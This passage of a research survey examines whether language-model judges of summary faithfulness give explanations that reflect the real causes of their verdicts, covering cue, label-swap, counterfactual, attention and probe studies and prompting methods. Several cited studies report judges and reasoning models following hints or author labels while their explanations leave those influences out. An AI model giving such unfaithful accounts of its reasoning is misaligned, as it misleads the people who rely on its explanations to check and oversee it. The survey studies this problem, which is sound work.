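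Removing irrelevant text didn't help either. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4o check each summary sentence against one document at a time and accept it if any document supported it. Average accuracy across eight collections was 63.3, slightly below the 64.1 GPT-4o achieved with the whole source. Separating the documents should have raised the score if irrelevant ones were a serious distraction, but it also prevented GPT-4o from combining facts across documents.

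Judges do seem to perform worse on much longer sources. *LongNovel* (2026) tested commercial and open models as judges of novel summaries and found that the performance of both tended to fall as the text got longer. In the longest settings, some open models repeated themselves or wrote a new summary instead of checking the one they were given. GPT-5.2-chat reached an accuracy of 0.75 in the longest setting when a program first selected relevant passages for it.

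Another difficulty arises when a summary sentence resembles many parts of the source. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) found that six automatic scoring programs were less reliable for such sentences in summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. These programs return scores without explanations, but a judge that has to name the relevant passage might have the same problem because it has more similar passages to choose from, though this is an inference.

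The other recent studies used different tasks:

- **Position.** *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) placed errors in financial documents. Models found the errors near the end most easily and those in the middle least easily.
- **Arrangement of evidence.** *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that success in checking claims depends on how the evidence is organised in the prompt as well as on whether it is there.
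- **Irrelevant passages.** *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that misleading passages can harm answers to questions even when the right document is present.
- **Irrelevant pages.** In *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026), adding pages without relevant evidence lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 54.4% to 43.2%, again on questions about documents.
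- **Irrelevant context for newer models.** *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) asked about companies. For one group of questions about founding years, irrelevant text overturned half of the answers that GPT-5 had previously got right.

The result for GPT-5 may be less alarming than it looks, because it comes from a different situation. The model first answered from memory and then received text that didn't help. A model judging a summary has a source that determines the answer, so it may be harder to distract.

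These experiments support the view that length and arrangement can change verdicts, but none of them, including those on summaries, measured whether explanations were correct. Length can't be the whole cause of wrong explanations, because the judges in FINAL made all the mistakes described above on ordinary news articles.

### The same mistakes from different models

In SummExecEdit, different models often made similar mistakes about the same summary. This suggests that something about the source and summary misleads the models, or that the models share a weakness.

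Thorat and colleagues don't report how often the mistakes matched, but the 60 errors that all 22 models missed show how strongly the models' failures overlap. If each model had missed errors independently, at the rate the paper reports for it, this should practically never have happened:

```
chance that all 22 miss a given error = product of their miss rates
                                     ≈ 0.000000014
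expected number missed by all        ≈ 2,121 × 0.000000014
                                     ≈ 0.00003
```

Some errors are therefore much harder than others for every model. This could happen even if the models judge summaries in different ways, because people would also find some errors harder than others. A few of the 60 may not be errors, since some planted edits leave the summary faithful. Thorat and colleagues read all 60 and treated them as errors, but some were subtle shifts of meaning, which people also disagree about.

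All 22 models rejected five summaries that the benchmark labels faithful. Even Mistral-7B rejected them, although it rejected only about 2% of all summaries labelled faithful. Perhaps the annotators overlooked errors in these five, in which case some of the models' explanations may have been right.

Summaries written by language models may contain many subtle errors in which the model adds a plausible guess that the source doesn't state. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024) gives an example in which Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late, and they argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is likely, but neither of them says so. About 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B were plausible guesses like this, compared with 1% for BART, an older summarization model.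 Existing automatic checks were poor at detecting them.

Such guesses are hard to separate from valid deductions. A judge must reject "their son" but accept, in the asteroid example, that Hayabusa2 is Japanese. A stricter judge might catch the guess about Johnny, but it could also reject the correct deduction about Hayabusa2. Missed deductions were already among the most common false alarms in FINAL.

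Several judges can miss an error because it is subtle, but for them to blame the same wrong thing instead, the summary probably also needs to contain something else that looks like an error. In the Apollo example, several judges that missed the real errors might all misread "first man" as "only man" and choose Aldrin. Their agreement would then come from the summary and source, even if the judges had nothing else in common.

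Shared training is the other possible explanation. Developers train models on much of the same public text, and train some on the output of others, so the models may have learned the same facts and may overlook the same true additions. FINAL is consistent with this, because true additions were the largest group of missed errors for all four judges. The design of SummExecEdit could add to the effect, because language models wrote its errors under instructions to make them hard to detect, and other language models may be especially likely to miss them.

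Comparing models with people could help to show whether the cause lies in the text or in the models' shared training. If people who miss the planted error blame the same passages as the models, the cause is probably in the text. If only the models blame those passages, shared training becomes more likely. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for explanations of summary errors.

Thorat and colleagues found that the kind of mistake doesn't depend on the model or prompt, but they could have missed real differences between models because they had only about 25 flawed explanations per model (350 from 14 models). With a sample that small, a model whose true misattribution rate was 45% could easily show a rate anywhere from about 25% to 65%. FINAL did find one difference between models. The hint increased false complaints from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama but not from Claude.

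## Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

An explanation can be correct without being the reason for the verdict. For example, the judge rejected the Apollo summary because of an attached note and only then detected the error in the ages. Comparing the explanation with the source won't reveal that the note caused the rejection.

A judge's explanation usually supports its verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, annotators read 390 judge explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu and worked out the verdict each one implied. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right one from 2%. This fit doesn't show that the stated reason produced the verdict, because a judge that wrote "no" for a bad reason and then came up with a better one would achieve the same fit.

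To find out what produced a verdict, researchers have to change something and run the judge again.

### Three kinds of experiment

The most common experiment adds a cue that should make no difference. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this design with multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor.
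3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

```
acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches
```

The rate leaves out cases where the model ignored the hint, because then there is nothing to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) applies a stricter version, with open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly without the hint. A model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer to such a question by chance.

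Researchers can also edit the judge's explanation, then have the judge generate its verdict again with the edited text in place. If the verdict stays the same however they change the explanation, the explanation probably had little effect on it. This test works only when the explanation comes before the verdict. Under the "detect and explain" prompt, the judge writes "no" first, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict, although it may still describe the reason accurately.

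A third approach is to change the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers delete or mask words and measure how much the output changes. Deletion can mislead when the task is judging summary faithfulness. Suppose Armstrong's age is the only error in the Apollo summary, and the judge cites the words "Neil Armstrong, 38". If researchers delete those words from the source, nothing there supports the summary's "39", so "inconsistent" is still the right verdict.

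A better test would be to change the age in the source to 39. If the judge then accepts the summary, its verdict depended on the age. If it still rejects the summary, something else was enough to produce the verdict. The same edit could expose the invented explanation about Aldrin. If the judge cites his landing as the error but accepts the summary once the ages match, the landing wasn't the reason for the rejection.

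SummExecEdit would suit this test because each faulty summary differs from a verified one by a single phrase. Researchers could restore the original phrase and run the judge again. Nobody appears to have published such a test for explanations of summary errors. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) takes a related approach to other tasks. The model itself proposes an edit that should change its answer, and the researchers check whether it does.

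All of these experiments need a control. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and that asking for an explanation can itself affect the answer. A changed verdict is informative only if the judge changes its verdict less often when researchers repeat the same prompt. Researchers also have to test each judge separately, because a cue that influences one model may be noise to another, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes.

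*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests based only on a model's responses can't separate two internal processes that respond identically to every change. Such tests can therefore reveal an unfaithful explanation, but they can't fully establish that an explanation is faithful.

### Labels that judges follow without mentioning them

In the cue experiments closest to this subject, judges compare two texts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels. The table shows how far the swap shifted each judge's choices, in percentage points, and how many explanations mentioned the dates.

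| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Mentioned | Stories: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. When the labels identified each text's author as a human or a language model, no judge mentioned the labels in more than 2% of its explanations.

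These percentages cover all explanations, including those for verdicts that the labels didn't change, so a faithful judge wouldn't need to mention the dates every time. But because GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points, it should have mentioned the dates at least sometimes.

An explanation can mention a factor that had almost no effect on the verdict, as well as leave out one that affected it. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

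### Author labels on summaries

Tapwal and colleagues ran similar experiments on a new collection of 1,000 summaries. Their judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge received a document and two summaries, chose the better summary or called a tie, and explained its choice in a few sentences.

In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers then varied what the judge saw about the authors:

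| Condition | Labels |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| True | Summary 1 is by a language model, summary 2 by an older program that extracts sentences |
| Flipped | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge with no useful information |
| Reveal-after | Flipped labels first, then the true ones |

"True" is a loose name here, because a language model had written both paraphrases.

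The judges worked in one of three ways. In the baseline, they gave a verdict and a brief explanation. A structured version told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first. The last version, called Proof-Before-Preference, locks the evidence before the judge states any preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and supports every note with an exact passage from the document or the summaries. It gives no verdict yet.
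2. It scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes. It can't edit them or add evidence.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and a one-sentence justification has to refer to the notes.

The difference was clearest when the judges first received flipped labels and then the true ones. The table shows how often they changed their verdicts.

| Judge | Baseline | Structured criteria | Locked evidence |
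|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Tapwal and colleagues attribute the baseline revisions to the labels, but they report no control in which they asked the judges again without new labels. Their own counts also cast doubt on this explanation. The baseline versions of Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 in all 1,000 comparisons with flipped labels, and in all 1,000 when they saw the true labels from the start. If the true labels had guided their revisions, they should have stayed with summary 1, but they abandoned it about four times out of five. If the experiments used the same pairs, being asked again may have mattered more than the content of the labels.

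Locking the evidence made verdicts more stable. With locked evidence, the judges called 82% to 94% of the blind comparisons ties, much as the human checkers did, and these rates hardly changed when labels were shown. The baseline judges never called a tie. Their printed prompt allowed ties, but the paper elsewhere describes them as forced to pick a side, so some of the difference may come from which answers they were allowed to give.

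Part of the stability also comes from the design. The judge writes the notes before the true labels appear and must base the scores on them, so a new label can do little to change the verdict. This doesn't prove that the notes give the judge's reasons, because the judge could see the first labels while writing the notes. And since nearly all the pairs were close to equal, the experiment can't show whether a judge with locked evidence would still notice a real error.

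Structured criteria alone did not offer this protection. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the judges' choices moved toward it by 4 to 11 percentage points in the baseline, 9 to 14 with structured criteria and at most 2 with locked evidence. A more confident tone had almost the same effects. Criteria such as completeness and fluency may simply give a judge acceptable-sounding reasons for preferring a longer or more assertive text.

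### Two results that need care

Tapwal and colleagues also report how strongly verdicts follow the labels. Their measure takes all the movement in verdicts between the blind condition and a labelled one, and calculates what share went toward the summary that the labels favour. For the baseline judges this share was 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with flipped labels. On their own, these figures suggest that the judges trusted correct labels and ignored false ones. The counts behind them don't support that. They show how often each baseline judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons:

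| Judge | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Every judge moved toward summary 1, whether the labels were true or flipped. The measure counts this as following the label when the labels are true and as resisting it when they are flipped.

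Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts. If the researchers did swap the labels, a simple preference for the summary labelled as a language model's work can't explain the pattern. A preference for whichever summary came first shouldn't explain it either, because the researchers randomised the order. The published results don't show what caused the pattern.

A share can also look large when the model's choices have changed very little. With locked evidence and true labels, Qwen's score was 0.77, although the rate at which it chose summary 1 rose only from 58 to 68 in 1,000.

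The other odd result concerns how much explanations changed when labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They define the change, or drift, as half the distance from 1, and report values of 0.75 to 0.81:

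```
drift  = (1 − cosine) / 2
cosine = 1 − 2 × drift

drift 0.75  →  cosine −0.50
drift 0.81  →  cosine −0.62
```

Two explanations of the same verdict about the same summaries share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their similarity should normally be well above 0. Even if the researchers forgot to halve the distance, the similarity would be only 0.19 to 0.25. Baseline drift in the padded-summary experiment was 0.14 to 0.18, which implies a much more typical similarity of 0.64 to 0.72. The higher drift figures seem more likely to come from a calculation or reporting mistake than from explanations that almost reversed their meaning.

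Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals and didn't repeat the experiments with different random seeds. Their task also differs from judging faithfulness, because the judges chose the better of two summaries and accuracy was only one consideration. Whether one summary contradicts its source is a more definite question, so a label might influence the answer less.

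### Editing a judge's list of errors

In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) edited judges' explanations in a setting closer to summary faithfulness. The judges, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, each listed the errors in a text, explained them and rated their severity from 1 to 5. Each judge then gave the text an overall score on a five-step scale from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". The researchers altered the list and had the judge generate the overall score again.

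One of the datasets, QAGS, contains 474 news summaries that the judges assessed for factual consistency. The table shows how often the score changed for summaries in which the judge had listed at least one error.

| Change to the list | Nemotron | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every severity rating by 2 | 21% | 60% | 28% |
| Rewrite every explanation to sound 2 levels worse | 29% | 23% | 8% |
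| Do both | 44% | 59% | 36% |
| Remove 2 errors | 36% | 80% | 50% |
| Add 2 invented errors | 26% | 45% | 24% |
| Add a critical error that covers the whole summary | 51% | 47% | 24% |

The invented critical error had the highest severity rating and an explanation that it ruined the summary's factual consistency. Qwen still gave 76% of the summaries the same score as before. Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that these error lists offer limited insight into how the judges reach their scores.

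Some of this stability may be reasonable. The judge still had the source and the summary in its prompt, so it could have recognised that the added error was false and ignored it. That would be correct, even though the test counts it as unfaithful. Scores already at the bottom of the scale also can't fall further.

Score changes in the wrong direction are harder to explain. Removing errors from the list should never lower a text's score, but it did in about 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some combinations of model and criterion. On another set of summaries, when the severity of every error was lowered by one level, Nemotron gave lower scores to about 10% of the summaries it had originally given the top score. Lowering the severity further restored the top score. Random variation between runs might explain some of these reversals.

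Terentowicz and colleagues also conclude that the judges respond more to the wording of an explanation than to the severity rating, but this isn't true of every judge. On QAGS, Qwen responded more to the ratings in all four comparisons, and Gemma did so whenever the errors became more severe.

Calculating the score from the list of errors guarantees that the list produces the score. TIGERScore, a system that Terentowicz and colleagues discuss, does this by adding up a penalty for each error, but its scores agree less well with human ratings. Such a rule may suit summary faithfulness better than overall quality, because even one real error makes a summary inconsistent. The rule would connect the list to the verdict, but the judge's reasons for listing each error would remain unknown.

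### Reasoning text in other tasks

Most of the wider evidence comes from questions with known answers. As Young recounts, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models followed biasing features added to prompts, such as a suggested answer, without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

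Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open models and found higher rates of acknowledgement, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer.

The measurement is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement all contributed to the difference. Even on the same 10,276 answers, the overall rate was 69.7% with one automatic classifier and 82.6% with another.

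Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final replies. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked only for an answer, and a one-letter reply has no room for a reason. The gap still matters for anyone who uses a reasoning model as a judge, because the short explanation that reaches an editor may leave out important information from the reasoning.

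Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests of this kind give too bleak a picture. Such tests look only for failures, and they become uninformative once models stop falling for the planted cues. Mayne and colleagues instead asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

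```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanation was more useful than one from another model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The original explanation was reasonable, so the researchers could tell it was unfaithful only by asking the second question.

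These results are compatible with the cue experiments, because an explanation can omit an improper influence and still describe the ordinary considerations well enough to be useful. Nobody appears to have measured the predictive gain for judges of summaries. Measuring it would show whether an explanation that cites Armstrong's age as the error helps people predict that the judge will accept a version with the right age.

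### The dispute over attention weights

Another idea is to examine the model's attention weights instead of its explanation. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the highest weights, for example on Armstrong's age, show what produced the verdict.

Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often disagreed with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each word. They also found very different weights that produced the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces an example in which the original weights focus on the garden that Sandra travelled to, but weights with a different focus give a similar output. This makes it hard to argue that the original focus explains the answer.

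Serrano and Smith tested attention weights the same year by removing tokens. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they often had to remove many tokens before the model changed its decision, but the tokens with the highest weights generally had more influence than those with the lowest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention weights explain a decision depends on what counts as an explanation. A decision may have several valid explanations, so finding another doesn't refute the original. They also objected to testing the weights separately from the rest of the model. A simpler model given the original weights performed better than one trained without them, but a simpler model given the alternative weights did poorly. The original weights therefore contained useful information that the alternatives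 lacked.

Both sides of the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions have a point, because the weights can carry information without identifying the cause of a particular decision. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that theory doesn't decisively support either side.

The argument is also harder to apply to current judges. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the argument mostly concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A large language model has many layers, each with many such mechanisms, and after the first layer each position contains information from other tokens. When the model puts a high weight on the position of "39", it may therefore be using information that came from other tokens.

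*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) offers a practical compromise for a model that predicts which laws apply to a case. The researchers remove the sentences with the highest attention weights and check whether the prediction changes, so the weights only determine which sentences to test. With summaries, researchers would have to correct the relevant passage instead of deleting it, for the reason given earlier.

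### What internal methods could add

Newer methods use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these numbers. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning. Once the reasoning was complete, the probes did better. So the activations can contain evidence of an influence that the text doesn't make clear.

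A cause that nobody has planted is harder to discover. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 replies.

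Claude Opus 4.8 predicted which edits would change a model's behaviour no better with any of three activation-reading tools than with the text alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

For the Apollo summary, such a tool might show that the judge's activations represent Armstrong's age, Aldrin's landing and an inconsistency. An editor would still not know whether the age or the landing had led to the verdict.

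Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that models have special access to the causes of their own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own answers and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This seems to conflict with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations, but the two teams asked different questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained small models to give yes-or-no predictions, while Mayne and colleagues used free explanations from models of many sizes.

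Models that judge summaries would be good subjects for internal methods because the causes of their verdicts are comparatively easy to test. Researchers could restore the original phrase in thousands of faulty summaries, record which verdicts changed, and train a probe to predict those changes from the judge's activations. They could then use the probe on summaries that can't be edited cleanly, for instance to check whether a judge had reacted to a generally careless style. This requires access to the model's activations, which commercial interfaces usually don't provide. People who use those models as judges can still change the labels, the summary or the source and ask again.

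## Prompts and training that change explanation quality

People who use a judge through a commercial interface can change how they ask for an explanation, but can't retrain the judge. Developers who train their own judge can also reward it for good explanations, provided they can define a reward that doesn't go to bad ones too.

### Five ways to ask for a list of errors

Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared several prompting methods on FINAL, the benchmark where a judge must list every inconsistency in a summary. The scores below are averages over their four judges.

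| Method | What the judge does | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Lists the inconsistencies straight away | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Examples | Sees a few worked examples, then lists | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning first | Thinks step by step, then lists | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Single facts | Splits the summary into short facts, checks each, describes any errors and merges repeats | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
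| Verdict, then search | Decides whether the summary is consistent, and lists errors only if it isn't | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Reasoning first has the best F1, but nearly all of its advantage over the plain prompt is in recall. Average precision rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, a change that combines large increases and large decreases. The next table uses each judge's precision and recall to estimate how many items it listed per 100 known errors.

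| Judge | Real errors, plain | Real errors, reasoning | False items, plain | False items, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 51 | 15 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 67 | 7 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49 | 54 | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53 | 54 | 53 | 38 |

With the plain prompt, Claude and GPT-4o reported too few errors, while Gemini and Llama flagged a lot of content that was fine. With reasoning, Claude and GPT-4o found more real errors but also raised more false alarms, while Gemini and Llama dropped many false alarms without missing more real errors. So only Gemini's and Llama's reported errors became clearly more likely to be real.

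Peisakhovsky and colleagues conclude that fixed steps are less effective than free reasoning. Splitting the summary into single facts did worse with Claude (an F1 of 0.62 against 0.67) and especially with Gemini, whose recall fell to 0.30, but the two methods were within 0.01 of each other with GPT-4o and Llama.

One difficulty with splitting is that the same error can appear in several facts. In the example about Philips, the facts "Amazon was investigated" and "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" both name the wrong company. The judge describes the error twice and then has to identify the two descriptions as duplicates.

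Splitting claims into single facts does little to improve the verdicts of newer models either. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split claims before other models checked them. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.1 to 76.6 and GPT-5.2's fell from 86.1 to 85.9, while the cost of checking went up two to four times. Eliav and colleagues got much better results with splitting, but they measured whether models cited the right evidence, and they tested only 40 claims.

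Splitting summaries into sentences, a coarser split, helped GPT-4, an older model. Tang and colleagues had it judge whole summaries and also judge them one sentence at a time, counting a summary as inconsistent if any sentence failed. Its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8 with the first method and 75.1 with the second. With the second method, readers can also see which sentence to check, even if the explanation is poor.

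### Errors that the judge never looks for

The "verdict, then search" method has high precision but low recall. If the judge accepts the Apollo summary in the first step, it never searches for errors, so it misses both the wrong age and the wrong landing date.

In another run, Peisakhovsky and colleagues kept the same search prompt but replaced the judge's verdict with the correct label. The difference in recall between the two runs is the size of this loss, which comes from the summaries that the judge wrongly accepted.

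| Judge | Recall with correct labels | Recall with its own verdicts | Share of findable errors lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.41 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 30% |

The judges did find these errors when they had to search. The researchers confirmed the pattern by turning the lists from the reasoning prompt into verdicts, counting a summary as inconsistent if the judge had listed anything. These verdicts had a higher F1 than the ones the judges gave when asked directly.

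Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to list every error makes a judge read more thoroughly, and that a yes-or-no question makes it cautious. They didn't test either idea. The loss comes from making the search for errors depend on the verdict. Answering before thinking doesn't explain it, because the judges reasoned step by step before giving their verdicts.

The high precision of this method is partly another selection effect. Llama's precision was 0.76 with its own verdicts but only 0.65 with the correct labels. The correct labels already remove every faithful summary, so Llama's own verdicts can do better only by also removing faulty summaries whose errors it explains badly, not by improving its explanations. By the same arithmetic as above, at least half of its complaints about those summaries would have been false.

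The method missed fewer errors when a different model did the first step. With TrueTeacher, a specialised checker with 11 billion parameters, average recall was 0.52 and precision was 0.71, which gave the same F1 as reasoning first. This may suit an editor who would accept missing a few more errors in order to read fewer false complaints.

### Explaining before or after the verdict

Two older papers seem to contradict the finding that reasoning first helps, but neither does so clearly.

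*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* says in its text that 8 of 12 models gave better verdicts when they answered first and gave evidence afterwards. But in the paper's table, reasoning first does better for 10 of the 12 models, with an average balanced accuracy of 71.1 against 67.3 for answering first. Swapped column labels wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because answering first would then do better for 10 models, not 8. The claim in the text is therefore weak evidence against reasoning first.

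In the table, reasoning helped much less than in FINAL. It improved on the plain prompt by less than one point on average, and GPT-4 dropped from 91.3 to 85.7. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. Each faulty sentence contained one simple planted error, and the judge only had to say yes or no. In FINAL, a faulty summary has almost two errors on average, and a judge that stops at the first one loses recall. Newer models may also make better use of reasoning, but the two studies have no model in common, so their results can't separate the two causes.

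Tang and colleagues measured whether a judge gives the same verdict when asked again. They ran each judge on the same sentences three times with a prompt for the verdict alone and three times with a prompt that also asked for a brief explanation. An agreement of 1 means the verdicts always matched, and 0 means they matched no more often than chance.

| Judge | Verdict only, interviews | Verdict only, meetings | Explanation too, interviews | Explanation too, meetings |
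|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| WizardLM-30B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| WizardLM-13B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

This prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so if the weaker judges complied, only the longer instruction could have affected their verdicts, not the act of writing an explanation. Tang and colleagues suggest that the request for an explanation made the task more complex.

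Lower agreement also didn't mean lower accuracy. Asking for explanations slightly raised average accuracy for four of the six judges, including WizardLM-13B, whose agreement on the council meetings had fallen from 0.54 to 0.18. The open models were close to guessing under both prompts, so their results are a poor guide to how a capable judge would behave. GPT-4's accuracy and agreement hardly changed.

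More recent results also suggest that a strong judge can write an explanation without its verdicts getting much worse. Si and colleagues tested models with two prompts. Both asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and one also asked for a readable explanation between the two. Adding the explanation lowered GPT-4o's score from 76.1 to 75.7 and GPT-5.2's from 86.1 to 86.0. The largest drop among the stronger models was 2.2 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, while GPT-4.1 gained a point.

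Results on the three measures can differ without conflicting. A judge finds more errors when it reasons before writing its list. Asking for an explanation made weak judges from 2023 less consistent, but it barely affects the verdicts of most stronger models.

### Telling the judge what kinds of error to look for

A prompt can also describe the errors that summaries tend to contain. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, gave judges a list of five:

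- a wrong action or relation
- a wrong person, thing or attribute
- a wrong time or place
- a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong entity
- an addition that the source doesn't support

The prompt describes each type of error, sometimes with an example, and the judge reasons about whether the summary contains any of them. If it finds none, the summary counts as consistent.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, this prompt averaged 58.1 across five kinds of text, compared with 56.5 for a plain prompt and 53.5 for a general instruction to reason step by step. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised accuracy from 60.0 to 69.0 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles but lowered it from 66.9 to 62.8 on dialogues. Checking the summary in windows of about 30 words raised the overall average to 59.9. Shorter windows weren't necessarily better, because a pronoun may refer to someone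 named outside the window.

These scores measure verdicts and consistency ratings. A judge that reported a wrong person when the real error was the date would still get full credit, so the results don't show whether the list of error types improved explanations.

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, adding examples of pronoun errors to the prompt barely helped GPT-4 tell them from other errors. The share of its "yes" answers that were right rose from 19.8% to 20.5%. The paper also tried combining the questions about all the error types into one instruction, but most models couldn't keep to the format, and the results were left out.

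### Training on reasons written by another model

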